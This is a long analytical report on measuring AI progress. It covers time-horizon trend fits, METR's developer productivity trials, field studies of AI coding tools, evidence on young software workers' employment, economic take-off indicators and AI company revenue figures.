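A driver of progress can also run out. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's time horizons fit a coming plateau about as well as they fit continued exponential growth. Their analysis covered 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and did not use the index.

Their first test was a single S-curve, which grows exponentially at first, passes an inflection point where it stops getting steeper, and levels off. The best fit put the inflection on 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their second model treats base capability and reasoning as separate technologies that multiply each other:

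horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The base and reasoning terms each follow their own S-curve over time, weighted by γ₁ and γ₂. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The fitted inflections were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from larger models and more data were fading when reasoning arrived and kept the total growing. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can keep growing almost exponentially until the last one passes its inflection. Their best point is that a good exponential fit to the past therefore does not show that the growth will last.

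The fits themselves are weaker. Ge and colleagues judged them by squared error in minutes, so the few newest models with long horizons dominate the result. METR fits the logarithm, which weights models with 2-minute and 2-hour horizons equally. Ge and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison unfair, that their curves have more parameters, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

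Later results exceeded the predictions of both curves. The single S-curve has its inflection in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of one and a half to two hours. An S-curve is at half its final height at the inflection, so this one levels off at roughly three to four hours. METR later measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. The two-part model stays close to METR's original seven-month doubling until July 2026. Starting from the 2.7 hours of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, that pace would give just under 6 hours by July 2026, but before then METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

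There was no visible slowdown around the projected inflection either. An S-curve's percentage growth falls to half its initial rate by the inflection point, so the slowdown should have begun well before June 2026. Yet the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. METR's November update also shows no sign of a plateau.

None of this refutes the broader idea. Ge and colleagues predict a plateau only if no new breakthrough comes along, and if growth continues, anyone can attribute it to a breakthrough afterward. The hypothesis would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance what would count as a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they did not claim to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

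### Converting points into time horizons

Index points are abstract, so people like to convert them into METR's hours. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that, when the index was launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same relation, with the horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

A doubling takes ln(2) / 3.69, or 0.19, of their units. One unit is about 24 index points, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points. At 5 points per doubling, growth of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, in line with the 129 days that METR found for the period since 2023.

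Epoch AI compared the index with METR's 50% horizon at launch, but people also apply the rule to the 80% horizon. This works if success rates fall with task length as steeply in new models as in old ones, because the two horizons then double together.

The rule describes an average, and individual models can be far from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 were within 0.6 points of each other on the index in late 2025. Their 50% horizons on METR's original suite were 39, 122 and 91 minutes respectively, though the two measurements did not always use the same reasoning settings. METR's tasks are mostly software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's long horizon fits the pattern that Claude models do better at coding than expected from their overall scores.

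There is little data to check the rule against beyond the range METR can measure. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, applies the same idea to Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks. The relation fitted earlier models almost perfectly and predicted a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's suite has no tasks long enough to test the first figure. The second is about half a doubling above the 4 hours that Naam cites from METR's chart.

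Small errors in the conversion rule produce larger errors in longer projections. Epoch AI projects that its trend will reach 170 at the start of 2027, 20 points above GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 3 hours. If the horizon doubles every 5 points, it would then be 48 hours, compared with 96 hours if it doubles every 4 points and 30 hours if it doubles every 6. Ho and colleagues extended the conversion to October 2028 and projected a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. This interval does not account for the possibility that the conversion stops working at such lengths.

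## AI and the productivity of software developers

A model can score well on benchmarks without making anyone more productive. Researchers look for productivity gains first in software development, for several reasons. Programmers adopted AI early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily. Automatic tests can check much of what programmers produce, and sites such as GitHub keep a dated record of every change. Faster programming could also speed up AI research, which depends heavily on code.

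Most studies count units from these records. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together with a short description. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project. Another developer usually reviews it, and accepting it is called merging. A repository holds a project's code, and a release is a version packaged for users.

### A randomized trial with the tools of early 2025

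Early experiments used artificial tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Access to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, sped them up by 56%. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the model's training data. They instead ran a trial for METR on real work.

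In "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity", 16 experienced developers earned $150 an hour working on large open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including revisions after review, and usually recorded their screens. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, developers could not appear faster by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

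The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, to about 1.5 times what their later estimate implied. Outside experts had predicted larger cuts, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were still fairly good at judging which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which may be why it felt faster.

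The screen recordings showed developers spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten conventions unavailable to the AI. They call this analysis speculative because 246 tasks are too few to separate that many causes.

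The trial was randomized, so it provides strong evidence, but only on a narrow question. People who have known a codebase for five years need less help with it than almost anyone else, and Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Developers have also since replaced the tools used in the trial with much stronger ones.

### The follow-up and the developers who wanted to keep their AI

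METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a similar design. It involved 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

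An experiment can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold some tasks from it. Suppose a developer has four five-hour tasks, which AI shortens by 5%, and one 20-hour task, which AI shortens to two hours. With AI, the five tasks take 21 hours instead of 40, a cut of 48%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the measured cut is only 5%. But the 48% figure may overstate the benefit, since the developer might never have thought that task worth 20 hours.

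The trial had other problems. METR had lowered the pay to $50 an hour, so some refusals may have been due to the lower pay. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The trial and the interviews together reasonably support this, but the trial alone supports it only weakly, and METR's fuller account calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The refusals are informative because turning down paid work means giving up money, while giving a favourable answer in a survey does not. But they cannot show whether AI made developers faster or just made the work more pleasant.

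METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments with fixed tasks. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but would also make developers who rely on AI harder to recruit.

### A company that set out to double its output

Field studies avoid the problem of refusals because they observe people at their normal work. A study by He and colleagues examined a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

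To estimate how much AI increased developers' output, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they first used an AI tool. They used 113 developers who never adopted AI to estimate how output would have changed without it. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came at once, and the rest grew as developers used the tools more.

This estimate excludes anything that affected the whole company in a given month. This is sensible, but it may also exclude some of the effect of AI, because better models reached everyone at about the same time. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the gain ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lower estimates could be due to chance. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so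 the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

A public target gives people a reason to inflate the number of pull requests, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes increased more than routine ones. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

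Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out slower damage, because more lenient reviewing could keep the merge rate high and defects may surface long after the code ships.

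Reviewers elsewhere may also be under strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations and finds that pull requests with traces of AI typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than other pull requests. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it.

He and his colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on tokens. Its spending on its main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects.

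### From code written to software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, as in the original Copilot; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take a whole task and return a pull request.

They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison group because many were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the estimated increases about five to seven months after adoption.

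| Output per week | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none estimated | 1.3 times |

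Commits rose by about 180% in total and releases by about 30%. The last column adds up effects from different groups, some of which adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so no single group shows the combined gain. The release figures come from a much smaller sample, because the method only works for developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tools. For interactive agents, the effect on releases ranges from about zero for OpenAI's Codex to 29% for Claude Code.

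The percentages are averages across developers, so total output may have grown much less. If one person goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

People may also adopt a tool just when they are about to work harder, which would inflate the tool's estimated effect. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect, while Docker, which packages software, was followed by a 23% rise in commits. Even if the whole rise after Docker is bias, most of the 109% for interactive agents remains. Earlier randomized experiments found a gain of about 26% from autocomplete, somewhat below the 36% in the table. The data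 cover only public code, and the method finds about a quarter of the people who use GitHub's autonomous agent, according to GitHub's internal count.

The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised programmers' output by only 3.6%.

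### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

One reason for the drop from commits to releases is that writing code is only part of the job. If coding takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 30 are coding. If coding becomes five times faster, it takes 6 hours and the project takes 76, making the project about 1.3 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the project would still take 70 hours, a speed-up of 1.43 times.

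| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding five times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 |

But the other work may not stay the same. If checking the AI's code adds 10 hours to the project, the total is 86 hours and the speed-up drops to 1.16. If it adds more than 24 hours, the project takes longer than it did without AI, even though the coding is five times faster. That could produce a slowdown like the one in METR's first trial.

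Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human effort. When the output of one step rises by a factor A and human effort is fixed, the output of the next step rises by

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The numbers in this formula were chosen to fit the autocomplete results. The −3 comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28, and the formula gives a 54% rise in files. Repeating the calculation for each later step gives rises of 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for repositories and 9% for releases, close to the measured values. Even with unlimited code, releases would rise by only about 9%, because human effort at the later steps already limits output.

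This model holds human effort fixed at every step, although people can move the hours they save into review or testing. It also underestimates the gains in files, commits and pull requests from interactive agents by roughly two-thirds, which makes sense if agents help with later steps too. The limit can therefore rise as AI takes over more of the process.

### New apps without more users

More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces and measured how much people used them in their first three months. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from 2023, to about 13,000 a month. New apps in Google's Android store recovered modestly after a long decline, and releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software,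 did not accelerate.

Total use of each month's new apps stayed flat or fell. The researchers had to use the number of ratings as a proxy for use on Apple's store, where the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads grew from 18% to 31%.

Many of the extra apps may be poor, but good ones may also go unnoticed because people have limited time and search rankings have limited space. The data cannot separate these explanations. Counting only new apps also leaves out improvements to existing ones. The marketplaces exclude the software that companies build for themselves, which is where a firm like the one He and colleagues studied would see much of its gain. The results are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of popular new apps, but weak evidence about how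 well AI can program.

### What each measure says about capability

Developers' gains could come from better models or from learning to use them. He and colleagues could not separate the two. When they added a fake model release to their analysis, in a month with no real release, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their extra output levelled off under two versions of the underlying model and rose sharply after Anthropic released a third, Claude Opus 4.5. Early adopters of autocomplete, where the underlying model hardly changed, saw no such rise. This suggests that better models drove much of the later gain, although the evidence is a single jump in one group of enthusiasts.

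The table ranks six measures by how well each indicates what AI can do. A ranking by economic value would be quite different, with use near the top. Pull requests rank above releases because they are closer to the work AI does, so human delays distort them less. A large rise in releases would still be important, since it would suggest that AI was also helping with testing, review and launch.

| Measure, most informative first | Main weakness | Change that would signal a jump |
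|---|---|---|
| Time in a controlled trial | Few people, and some withhold tasks | Time on tasks set in advance halves in large, familiar projects, with few tasks withheld |
| Pull requests | Targets and lenient review can raise the count | Old repositories gain as much as new ones, while human review and reverts hold steady |
| Releases | Depend on human work after the coding | Releases rise almost as fast as commits |
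| Self-reports | Wrong by a factor of 1.5 in METR's first trial | The same people's estimates double within a few months |
| Lines of code | Rise when AI writes wordier code | None alone; merged pull requests must rise too |
| Use of new software | Depends on demand and on people finding it | Total use rises with the number of new apps in several marketplaces |

Self-reports rank low but are still useful for tracking change if people's errors stay about the same. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* (VibecodedThis) reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers say AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026. Dividing by the error factor of 1.5 from the first trial would leave about 1.1 to 1.4. This correction is rough because value is different from speed and people may judge today's tools more or less accurately than they judged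 Cursor in 2025. Lines of code rank lower still. In the first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, but they took longer to finish.

All six measures lag behind improvements in the models. The company that He and colleagues studied approached its target only in the tenth month, so if tests of the models showed a jump in capabilities, a few months without change in pull requests or releases would be little reason to doubt it.

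## Hiring and employment in software work

Companies rarely change how many people they hire because of a benchmark score, so a change in hiring could show that AI is doing real work. If AI could do much of a developer's job, payrolls and job advertisements would eventually change, but later than the measures of output in the previous section. Even a large gain in capability could lower or raise the number of developers.

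### Fewer developers per project, more projects

When AI makes software cheaper to produce, each project needs fewer developers, but more projects become worth paying for. Suppose AI multiplies each developer's output by A, the price of software falls in proportion, and every 1% cut in price makes people buy about ε% more software. The number of developers then changes by a factor of

A^(ε − 1).

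If output per developer doubles, employment falls by 29% when ε is 0.5, stays the same when ε is 1, and rises by 41% when ε is 1.5. Employment could therefore stay flat whether productivity doubles or doesn't change.

The formula treats developers as interchangeable. But AI might take over the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners and make experienced developers more valuable, because they can direct and check its work. Total employment could then hold steady even as companies stop hiring beginners, so researchers study age groups separately.

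### The Stanford payroll studies

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. In August 2026, they published a revision with data up to June (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

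Their main sample follows the same set of firms from January 2021 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. This keeps changes in ADP's client list from looking like hiring and firing, but it also leaves out new companies, where some young developers may now be working.

The main measure of exposure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to rate how susceptible each task in an occupation is to automation by language models. The Stanford researchers ranked occupations by this score and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes cleaners and construction labourers. Chief executives are also in the most exposed group, so a high score doesn't mean AI can replace the worker.

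From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them.

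Most of the change came from reduced hiring. Young workers in both the most and least exposed jobs became less likely to leave their employers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still rose by 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use, which separate automation, where the user hands over a task, from collaboration, where the user works with the model. Employment among 22–25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, and the effect shrank with age. Collaborative use showed no such pattern for young workers. This difference is the paper's best evidence that AI is part of the cause, although it depends on one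 company's users and on Claude's own classification of their conversations.

The original 13% figure came from comparing exposure groups within the same firm and month. If a firm cuts all its hiring because borrowing has become expensive, every group shrinks together, and the comparison removes that effect. This result has weakened since 2025. With the original sample rules and the improved data, the decline was about 5% in the most exposed group, which could be due to chance, and about 12% in the next group. Looser sample rules give declines of about 7% and 11%, neither of which is likely to be due to chance.

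The researchers now lead with the 19% gap. It is easier to reproduce than their previous headline figure because it requires no modelling choices, but it is weaker evidence about AI because it doesn't remove the effects of firm-wide shocks.

### Software developers

The July 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* shows that employment since November 2022 has fallen sharply for software developers aged 22–25, fallen modestly for the next-youngest groups, and grown for older developers. Customer service representatives show a similar pattern. AI doing beginners' work could explain this, but so could companies that had hired too many people and then saved money by taking on fewer graduates.

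The evidence from pay is inconclusive. Base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22–25 than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have cut back mainly on lower-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those who remained. There may also have been fewer young people available to hire, which would both raise pay and reduce hiring.

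The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups was only 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, and could be due to chance. In the payroll data, it was 13 points. However, the two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They disagree mostly in education, health and public administration, so the disagreement matters less for conclusions about office work like programming than for those about the whole economy.

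### Rival explanations

Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later pulled back. A 2022 change to US tax law also stopped companies from deducting research and development costs, including software development, in the year they incurred them. Either could have reduced hiring even without AI. To test this, the Stanford researchers removed all computer occupations from their analysis, and the gap between the most and least exposed groups narrowed only slightly, from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. When they removed technology firms instead, the gap was 16.6 points.

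These tests show that over-hiring in technology and the tax change cannot explain the pattern across the economy. But the tests leave out young developers, so either factor could still explain why they in particular fared worse.

Relative to the least exposed jobs, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points from 2018–2019 to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. It was back near its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years. This is some evidence that companies were not only reversing the pandemic boom, since the decline should then have stopped in 2022.

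Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for differences between occupations to account for other explanations. The table shows employment growth among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group minus growth in the least exposed group, at firms with records since 2018.

| Adjustment for | Difference in growth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
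| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT, but adjusting for them makes almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software companies.

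Adjusting for education matters much more. It cuts the gap in half, and after all three adjustments the remainder could be due to chance. Whether to adjust for education is debatable, because the data cannot separate two possible explanations. If AI is best at the written, formal knowledge that people learn at university, a high share of graduates is part of how AI affects a job, and the adjustment hides some of AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged students' education and made graduates less attractive to employers, the adjustment is right.

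Remote work has the strongest evidence of any rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They argue that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so companies prefer experienced people. According to Fortune (2026), junior workers' share of new hires was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

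Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that AI can affect, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When Lambert and Schindler tested exposure to remote work and exposure to AI separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to nearly zero. Firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021–2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

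Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this test as closely as they could with ADP's data and got the opposite result. The AI effect grew, and remote work no longer predicted a fall in junior hiring. The two teams used different samples and defined juniors differently, one by role and work history and the other by age. Brynjolfsson's team also found slower growth for young workers even in AI-exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work alone cannot easily explain.

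The timing of the decline in junior hiring fits remote work better than AI as an explanation. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. On Stanford's dashboard, the decline in AI-exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and the dashboard attributes the earlier falls mostly to other causes.

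Software developers rank near the top for both exposure to AI and remote work, so comparing occupations does little to separate the two causes for them. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't should help, but the results conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern as in the payroll data, but no relation to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young developers somewhat, but the size of the effect is unknown.

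### Unemployment and job advertisements

Wu's September 2026 study found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. This does not contradict the payroll result, because the unemployment rate counts people who want a job and have none, whereas the payroll studies count jobs in particular occupations. A computer science graduate who becomes a health aide is employed but does not appear in the developer figures.

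In the ADP sample, total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9% from November 2022 to June 2026, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. A large shift between occupations can therefore leave unemployment almost unchanged. Some graduates may also have stayed in education or stopped looking for work, and neither group counts as unemployed. Wu's finding is good evidence against mass joblessness among graduates, which the Stanford researchers do not claim to see either.

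Job advertisements should change before payrolls do, since companies usually advertise before they hire. Lambert and Schindler found that the share of advertisements asking for no more than three years' experience fell by about 3 percentage points with the same increase in exposure to AI or remote work. But Wiles and Horton (2025), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that generative AI led employers to post more jobs that they were less intent on filling. More software vacancies could therefore reflect easier advertising rather than more demand for developers, so vacancy counts need to be checked against hires.

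### Signs of an economic take-off

If AI became able to replace most human labour, the effects would extend well beyond developers. Stanford's Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker, follows 12 US data series that should change if AI causes explosive growth. It builds on a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) gave these readings on 1 July 2026.

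| Evidence of take-off | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of national income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and related equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in labour productivity; growth in energy use; capital's share along the whole supply chain, for electronics and for the highest sector |

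Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. The supply-chain measures give the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with owners of capital rather than workers. If machines could build more machines without human labour, that share would approach 100%.

The researchers fit a trend to each series up to 2019, then simulate how the series might have varied if it had stayed at its 2010 level. A value higher than 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. If all 12 series had only fluctuated around their old levels, two or three would on average reach at least the mild category by chance. Six reached that category or higher in July, up from five in May.

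Because the comparison uses the 2010 level, a series that was already rising can be rated "strong" just by continuing to rise. Both indicators rated "strong" were already rising, so they provide little evidence about AI. Growth in output and productivity, which would be the clearest sign of a take-off, has not departed from past trends. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab itself sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

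### How long the delay is

Companies take time to benefit from new AI tools, and even the enthusiastic company in the previous section needed ten months to approach its productivity goal. Managers then have to change their hiring plans, and hiring fewer people affects the workforce only gradually.

Employment falls slowly when companies reduce hiring without dismissing anyone. Suppose an industry employs 100 young developers, a third of them leave or grow out of the age group each year, and companies replace them all. If companies then cut hiring by 20%, employment falls to 93 after one year, 89 after two and 86 after three, and eventually approaches 80. The annual number of hires falls by the full 20% in the first year, so it is a much earlier signal than the number of people employed.

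Publication adds another delay. The Stanford dashboard comes out monthly, but its makers needed years of data to see a pattern and first reported one in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. The national survey they used for comparison in August 2026 ended in 2024. A reasonable guess for the total delay is one to two years for payroll data, and probably longer for productivity statistics covering the whole economy.

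If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months. The employment figures for mid-2026 therefore mostly reflect companies' decisions about the tools of 2024 and 2025, and many of those decisions were made before agents could work alone for hours.

A flat series is weak evidence of slow progress. Fast progress could also produce one, either because of this delay or because cheaper software created enough new work. The evidence would be stronger if the series stayed flat for several years and if entry-level hiring and output per developer were also flat, because extra demand could not then be masking a productivity gain.

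## Revenue, investment and adoption by firms

Companies can change their AI spending much faster than their headcount. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each token they use. These customers can double their spending the week a better model comes out, or stop spending if they find a model disappointing.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Customers pay for what works on their problems, including messy ones that no test covers. Training a model on leaked test questions raises its score but gives customers no reason to keep paying. Todd thinks prices are more likely to understate the value of AI than to overstate it, because free models force sellers to compete.

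### Run rates and yearly revenue

AI companies usually announce revenue as a run rate, which projects recent sales over a whole year. According to a Reuters columnist quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding the last 28 days of usage-based sales multiplied by 13 to monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. The figure therefore reflects only about one month of sales, and an unusually busy month raises the whole annual projection.

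If sales grow steadily by a factor g per year, a calendar year's revenue is only this fraction of the run rate at the end of it:

(1 − 1/g) / ln(g).

If a company's sales grow steadily, its revenue for the year is 72% of its year-end annualized run rate when sales double each year and 39% when they grow tenfold. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.59 billion.

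The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Auditors must check its yearly figures, but usually not its quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from executives and people who have seen its investor presentations.

| Period or date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
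| 2023 | Run rate $2 billion (finance chief) | Revenue $41 million (audited) |
| 2024 | Run rate $6 billion (finance chief) | Revenue $386 million (audited); run rate about $1 billion at year-end (company) |
| 2025 | Run rate over $20 billion (finance chief) | Revenue $4.59 billion (audited); run rate about $9 billion at year-end (company) |
| First quarter of 2026 | No figure | Revenue $4.7 billion (filing, by subtraction) |
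| Second quarter of 2026 | Revenue about $6.7 billion (implied by third-quarter growth) | Revenue $11.56 billion (filing) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue $10 billion (unnamed source) | Revenue $16.96 billion (filing) |
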